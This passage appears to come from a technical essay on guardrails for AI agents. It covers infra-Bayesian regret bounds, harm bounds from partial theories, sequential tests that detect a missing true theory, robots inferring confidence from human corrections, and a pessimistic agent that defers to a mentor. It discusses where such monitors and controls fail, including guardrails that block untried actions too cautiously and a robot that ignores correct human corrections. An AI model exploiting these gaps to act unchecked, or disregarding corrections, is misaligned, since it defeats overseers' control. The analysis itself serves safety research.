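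Naming tails after tails is clearly right. If the agent also names tails after heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case expectation is 0.5. If it names heads after heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case expectation is only 0.25. The best plan is therefore to name tails after either result.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately and forgets the branch that did not happen, either answer could earn 0, so the two look equally good. The agent then has no reason to stick to its plan. Kosoy and Appel solve this by storing two things for each distribution in the set: a scaled probability distribution and an offset. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the pair as $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Its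 value for a reward function $f$ is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair becomes

$$\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big)$$

Here $L$ is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others. The agent restricts the distribution to the histories that fit and adds the reward it would have expected on the rest to the offset. It then rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

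In the coin example, heads had probability 0.5, so each environment has a scale of 0.5. The offset, which is what the agent would have expected from the tails branch, is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Before rescaling, naming tails is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, and naming heads is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent therefore prefers tails, as it had planned. If the set contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

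### What the regret bounds promise

The guarantees of infra-Bayesianism concern regret, the reward an agent misses while it is learning. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action $a$ in each of $T$ rounds, sees an outcome $o$ and earns a reward $r(a,o)$. A hypothesis $K$ gives a set $K(a)$ of outcome distributions for each action. The environment is consistent with $K$ if its distribution always lies in the set for the chosen action. Within that limit it may change from round to round, and even respond to the agent's past behaviour. The best average reward the agent could guarantee if it knew $K$ is

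$$V_K = \max_a \min_{P \in K(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}[r(a,o)]$$

and its regret is $T\,V_K$ minus the total reward it expects, in the worst environment consistent with $K$.

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves that for a large class of such problems, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over 10,000 rounds is about 100 units, or 0.01 per round. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The agent learns the average total and guards against the worst split, without modeling why residents choose one destination over the other.

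Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with several steps and again obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for single-step problems in which rewards and constraints are linear and the sets of actions and outcomes are balls. They also show that several small generalisations of these problems are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably do not exist.

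These results still assume realizability, in the sense that at least one set in the collection must contain the true distribution. A designer can ensure this by including the set of all distributions, but that set guarantees only the worst-case reward of the best action. Several sets can contain the true distribution at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the sets that contain the true distribution are narrower.

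The comparison is also weaker than the usual one, because it measures the agent against the best guaranteed reward rather than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that, in some tasks with several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes the weaker comparison hard to avoid.

For a guardrail, the more serious limitation is that regret adds up over time. If the worst outcome adds one unit of regret, a total of 100 units could include 100 of the worst outcomes. The algorithms also learn by trying actions. In a simpler algorithm that Kosoy and Pathak use as an introduction, the agent starts with too narrow an estimate of what can happen, so its worst cases are too optimistic. It plays an action repeatedly, averages the outcomes, and widens the estimate if the average falls outside it. At the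 chemical plant, such an agent would close the valve to find out what happens.

### What pessimism costs

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems with no lasting state. In one test, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while a Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability.

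| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set of distributions protects the agent from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The agent's hypotheses always included the true kind of world, so the experiment tests what happens when the true theory has too little prior probability, not when it is missing.

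Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning. In another test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward, however long the first arm gives rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive, but their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

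### Partial theories and the harm bound

Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is to bound harm using only partial explanations of the evidence, since a complete theory is usually too large to compute with. Bengio compares these partial explanations to the cautious "stories" people tell about what could go wrong before a dangerous decision. Such bounds might not need positive prior weight on one model that is correct about everything. The work on robust bandits shows that learning from partial hypotheses is possible, but it bounds regret rather than the probability of harm from a single action. Bengio's later design for an honest predictor still requires a correct causal model in its class.

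Part of the harm bound does carry over to partial theories, by a small change to the supermartingale argument. Suppose each theory forecasts only some observations. When the next observation $z$ arrives, the theories that made no forecast keep their weight. A theory $i$ that did make one has its weight multiplied by $P_i(z)/\bar P(z)$, where $\bar P$ is the weighted average of the forecasts made. The weights still add up to 1. Call a partial theory correct if, whenever it makes a forecast, it gives the true probability in the light of everything observed so far. If $W_t$ is the inverse of its weight, then whenever it makes a forecast

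$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}] = W_t \sum_{z:\,P_i(z)>0} P_i(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_i(z)} \;\le\; W_t$$

and otherwise $W_t$ does not change. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the theory's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. It therefore stays in a credible set with $\alpha$ below that product. If it is also correct about the harm from an action, the highest estimate among the credible theories that cover the action is not too low. Learning theorists use the same device to combine forecasters they call specialists or sleeping experts.

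The designer now needs, for each action, some correct partial theory with a positive prior that covers the action's harm. If different actions need different theories, the failure probabilities add up. A partial theory can be much shorter than a complete one. Under a prior that halves with each bit, a complete theory of 1,000 bits required an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-302}$, but a partial theory of 30 bits requires only $5 \times 10^{-11}$, which still allows a credible set of 20 billion theories. A correct partial theory also has to give exact probabilities where it makes forecasts, because the argument needs a single likelihood and a theory that gives only a range does not have one.

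Partial theories make overcaution worse. A complete theory that predicts disaster from an untried action has to predict everything else well to remain credible. A partial theory can predict only that disaster, so no observation can count against it unless someone tries the action, which the guardrail keeps blocking. If the designer ignored every theory that had not yet made successful forecasts, she would also ignore a correct warning about the relief valve from a theory that covers only the valve.

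## Detecting a missing theory and deferring to a person

In the relief valve example, both theories predict too many alarms. After 1,000 days the plant has had about 200, but the sensor theory predicts 250. The posterior still gives the sensor theory nearly all the weight, because the pressure theory is even further off and Bayes' rule only compares theories with one another. To find out that neither theory fits, the designer has to compare their predictions with the data directly. She also needs to decide what the guardrail should do if they don't match.

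### Checking a model against its own simulations

In a posterior predictive check, the designer draws a theory from the posterior, uses it to generate an artificial dataset as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. She then picks a feature of the data and counts how often the artificial datasets are at least as extreme as the real one in that feature. In the valve example, artificial records of 100 days contain 20 alarms or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so a real count of 20 is unremarkable. Artificial records of 1,000 days contain 200 alarms or fewer only about once in 10,000 tries, so a real count of 200 is strong evidence that something is wrong with the theories.

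Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that Bayesian statistics needs such checks even though they are not part of Bayes' rule. They compare the statistician to an employer, and an idealised Bayesian reasoner to an employee whom the employer cannot fully supervise. The reasoner starts out certain that one of its theories is exactly true. The statistician does not share that certainty, so she must question the whole set of theories herself. Adding a catch-all hypothesis would not remove this need, since nobody can calculate its likelihood.

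Some Bayesians object that anyone who rejects the whole set of theories must have others in mind, and should add them and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every theory that might be correct, and that scientists often know a theory is in trouble before they have a replacement. By the early twentieth century, the photoelectric effect, anomalies in Mercury's orbit and several other puzzles had shown physicists that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

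Gelman and Shalizi also describe a model of American elections that assumed income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs comparing it with survey data showed that it did not fit. A more flexible model showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

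With enough data, a check will reject almost any model, because almost every model is at least slightly false. Gelman and Shalizi therefore recommend checking for errors that would spoil the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. The result depends on which feature of the data is checked. Suppose the candidate set contains every possible chance of heads, and a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. The model passes a check on the number of heads, as it would for almost any sequence, because the posterior has already adjusted to that number. But it fails a check on the number of switches, because the artificial sequences have about 49 switches and the real one has 99.

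### Betting against every theory at once

A guardrail has to repeat its check as new data arrive, so the designer needs a test that stays valid no matter how often the guardrail runs it. The supermartingale argument provides one.

The test needs a rival predictor $Q$, which gives a probability to each observation before it arrives. Multiplying these probabilities gives $Q(z_{1:t})$, the rival's likelihood for the data so far. The test statistic divides this by the highest likelihood that any theory in the set achieves:

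$$E_t = \frac{Q(z_{1:t})}{\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}} P_\tau(z_{1:t})}$$

The rival can be treated as a gambler who starts with £1 against each theory and bets on every observation at odds that would be fair if that theory were true. The gambler's wealth against theory $\tau$ is then $Q(z_{1:t})/P_\tau(z_{1:t})$, and $E_t$ is the smallest of these amounts. If $E_t$ reaches 20, the gambler has turned £1 into at least £20 against every theory in the set.

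If the true theory is in the set, the rival cannot expect to profit against it. The maximum in the denominator is at least the true theory's likelihood, so

$$E_t \le \frac{Q(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}$$

The right-hand side is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If the alarm goes off when $E_t$ reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm over the guardrail's whole life is therefore at most 5 per cent.

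Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) introduced this construction for a fixed dataset in *Universal Inference*. They fit the rival on one half of the data and compare likelihoods on the other half. The proof needs no smoothness conditions, and an upper bound can replace the maximum likelihood when the maximum is too hard to compute. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the candidate set is allowed to overfit the data because the rival has to predict them in advance. In their survey of game-theoretic statistics, Ramdas and colleagues point out that the guarantee generally fails if the test uses averages for both the candidate set and the rival, or maxima for both.

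*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The rival theory predicts strict alternation, and the candidate set contains every possible chance of heads. After an even number of tosses $t$, the best candidate is the fair coin, with likelihood $2^{-t}$, so $E_t$ is $2^t$. $E_t$ is 64 after six tosses and passes 100 on the seventh.

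That rival knew the pattern beforehand. In the valve example, a rival that knew the true alarm rate of 20 per cent would gain 0.007 nats per day on the sensor theory and reach 20 after about 428 days. A more realistic rival starts with a uniform prior over alarm rates and learns from the records. If alarms occur at the average rate, this rival takes about 915 days to reach 20, because its early forecasts are poor. Even if the test were allowed a false-alarm rate of one half, it would take about 550 days. The credible set drops the pressure theory much sooner, after about 98 days, and the guardrail then permits the closed valve. The data quickly separate the two theories, but the sensor theory fits them too well for the test to reject it soon.

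The test does not use the prior, so a true theory that the designer listed with prior zero would still count in the maximum and suppress the alarm. She can avoid this by taking the maximum only over theories with a prior of at least $w$. An alarm is then evidence that the true theory is missing or has a prior below $w$, so it also tests the guess behind her choice of $\alpha$. The restriction is essential when the set is very wide. If the set contains a deterministic theory for every finite sequence, one of them always has likelihood 1, and without the restriction $E_t$ can never exceed 1. With the restriction, at most $1/w$ theories remain, so a rival that keeps predicting better than all of them will eventually raise the alarm.

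### Errors that the test misses

For independent observations and a finite set of theories, the logarithm of $E_t$ grows in the long run only if the rival has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the best-fitting theory in the set does. A rival that always assigned an alarm a 30 per cent chance would never show that the sensor theory is wrong.

A rival that learns can also miss a pattern. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues build a rival that learns how each digit depends on the previous digit. It detects strict alternation but fails on the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, because a 0 is followed equally often by a 0 or a 1. A rival that uses the previous two digits detects this pattern. The designer can average over rivals with longer and longer memories, and the average loses only a fixed number of nats to any one of them. But she cannot cover every departure, because if only the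 first toss came from a different coin, no later data would reveal it.

Some errors cannot be detected from the data. In the harm-recording example, the recording theory predicts every record perfectly, so no rival can predict the records better. The test also cannot distinguish theories that differ only about an untried action. If a theory misjudges a rare context, a rival that assigned harm a higher probability there could multiply $E_t$ by 100 at the first accident, but that is too late to prevent it.

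*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. A model can keep all the information it needs to predict rewards and still lose a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

### Is checking the set as hard as making the system safe?

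These limits suggest an objection to the whole approach. To verify that the candidate set is adequate, the designer has to know that some plausible theory in it is right about the harm from every action the agent might propose. If she knew that much about harm, she would hardly need the guardrail. Using a rival doesn't seem to solve this problem, because the rival could expose an error about the closed valve only if it accounted for the valve, and somebody would then have to check the rival.

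The objection is right about certifying the set, but showing that the set is flawed can be much easier, because a rival doesn't need to be true or to estimate harm. The rival that learns the alarm rate doesn't model the valves, yet it eventually shows that both theories of the plant are wrong.

A test that catches only some missing theories can also reduce risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of guardrails lack an adequate theory and that a test catches 60 per cent of these before any harm occurs. If an alarm always leads to a safe response, the share of guardrails operating with an undetected gap falls from 10 to 4 per cent. The drawback is that the test also raises some false alarms, which need a response too.

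The check's usefulness depends on whether dangerous errors tend to come with visible ones. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, argue that passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. A pass on the alarm records is therefore almost no evidence about unrecorded harm. If the designer loosened the guardrail's threshold because of that pass, the check could increase the risk.

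### Robots that cannot explain a correction

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this check to a robot that infers what a person wants from how the person moves its arm. Each candidate objective scores every path, and the robot assumes that people tend to choose paths that score well. Earlier systems fixed the strength of this tendency in advance, but this robot infers it together with the objective. Bobu and colleagues call it situational confidence. If the person's movements look close to random under every objective, confidence is low for all of them, which suggests that the right objective is missing.

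Low confidence also weakens learning, much as a low learning rate does in a tempered posterior. At zero confidence, every objective explains the movement equally well, so the robot's beliefs do not change.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features, the robot spread its belief over all the objectives at the lowest levels of confidence.

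The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Its confidence could also be too low. People who tried to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the right objective was on the list. Pooling all 12 demonstrations solved that problem.

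In a later study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. In some tasks they corrected the angle of the cup when the robot's model included only the cup's distance from the table. A robot with fixed confidence responded by changing the cup's height, and participants had to undo this. The robot that inferred its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour in these tasks, and did about as well as the other when its model included the relevant feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with this robot, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

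Bobu and colleagues warn that when the robot considers a richer set of objectives, at least one will explain almost any single movement, so the robot would need many varied examples to notice that an objective is missing. Their method also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong assumption about how people choose their movements.

They suggest that a robot with low confidence might stop and ask for clarification, or might ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction is dangerous in a safety system. The system in Carey's example also treated correct human objections as mistakes.

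### Safety margins that grow with prediction errors

A moving robot may have to react within a fraction of a second, which is too fast to ask a person. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) propose an automatic response for robots that plan with a learned world model. At each step, their filter compares the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the next observation. Recent errors determine the radius of a region around the next prediction. The filter evaluates the proposed action by the least safe state in that region, and switches to a cautious backup policy if that state is too dangerous. In the previous section the designer had to choose the radius around a theory, but here prediction errors set the radius, up to a maximum fixed beforehand.

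The filter was first tested on a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The filter's measured errors rose sharply, and it steered the car away from an obstacle. Another filter relied on disagreement among several predictive networks. The networks were all wrong in the same way, so disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. The same can happen in a Bayesian guardrail, whose remaining theories may agree because the data have ruled out the others.

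Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm, using recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received outdated observations, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the others. Their filter also reduced failures in a simulated task with a different robot programme, but more attempts ended unfinished when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model.

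Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the margin. With the settings from the simulated arm, there is a 95 per cent probability that this happens in at most about 32 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step run. The theorem assumes that the run resembles the calibration data, but the filter's own interventions can make the run differ. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method only reacts to errors and does not formally guarantee safety. It can help when a robot starts to slip some distance from an obstacle, because small errors come before the harm. The alarm records contain no such early signs of how the plant behaves with its valve closed.

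### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that combines worst-case reasoning with deference to a person. The agent keeps a posterior over models of its environment and selects the most probable models until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

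A mentor can act in the agent's place. At each step, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that environment. The agent defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero for every plan.

Their main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Write $\mu$ for the true environment and $P(\mu)$ for its prior. The theorem states that

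$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,P(\mu)}$$

The designer does not need to know what $E$ is, but a program must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. The proof uses an imaginary environment $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after that. The constant $c_E$ is the prior of $\mu_E$ divided by the prior of $\mu$. Both environments make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at $c_E$ until then. The supermartingale argument shows that the posterior of $\mu$ is unlikely ever to fall very low, so the posterior of $\mu_E$ is also unlikely to do so before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the agent's models. Any plan that causes $E$ at once then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses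 another plan or defers.

Theories like $\mu_E$, which paralysed the guardrail with a universal prior, make this agent cautious, but it can still proceed by deferring to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero, but they don't bound how long this takes. The agent must also be extremely cautious. If $P(\mu)$ is 0.01, $c_E$ is 0.001 and the designer tolerates a failure probability of 0.05, the models must cover 99.99995 per cent of the posterior.

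The theorem depends on $\mu$ being in the set, just as the harm bounds depend on $\tau^*$ being in theirs. If the prior of $\mu$ is zero, the formula divides by zero. Cohen and Hutter call the assumption innocuous for a set that contains every environment a program can approximate in a certain sense, but no computer can calculate the exact posterior over such a set.

### What deferral protects when the true environment is missing

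Part of the protection can survive without $\mu$, because any model can have a doomed twin. Suppose the set contains $K$ models, and each has a twin that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward. Let each twin's prior be $c$ times that of its partner. Whatever the data, at least one pair holds $1/K$ of the posterior or more, so its twin holds at least

$$\frac{c}{(1+c)K}$$

as long as $E$ has not happened and the posterior is defined. If $1-\beta$ is smaller than this, that twin is always among the agent's models, and the agent never causes $E$ first. The argument does not mention the true environment at all.

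For the chemical plant, let $E$ be closing the relief valve, and suppose the sensor and pressure theories each have a twin with $c = 0.001$. One twin always has a posterior of at least 0.0004995, so $\beta = 0.9996$ is enough. The agent then leaves the valve open or defers to the mentor, even after the data have ruled out the pressure theory.

But the designer had to think of the valve. A twin for "any action that causes an explosion" would need a program that could identify those actions. She could instead give every untried action its own twin, but with 1,000 actions sharing the same total weight, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9999996, and the mentor would have to be the first to try each one.

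Without the twins, the agent's rules for deferring offer little protection. Once only the sensor theory remains plausible, closing the valve looks good even in the worst case, so the agent may not ask a person. A more reliable trigger for deferring would come from outside the agent's theories, such as an alarm from the sequential test or a fixed rule that a person must decide on certain actions.

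Cohen and Hutter let the mentor choose the action rather than only veto proposals, because a person with only a veto may not recognise a dangerous sequence, even one they would never have carried out themselves. This protects against dangers that the mentor avoids out of habit as well as those they understand, but not if the mentor closes the valve. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so if the mentor once closes the valve safely at low pressure, the agent may be free to close it later at high pressure, unless the set treats the two as separate events.
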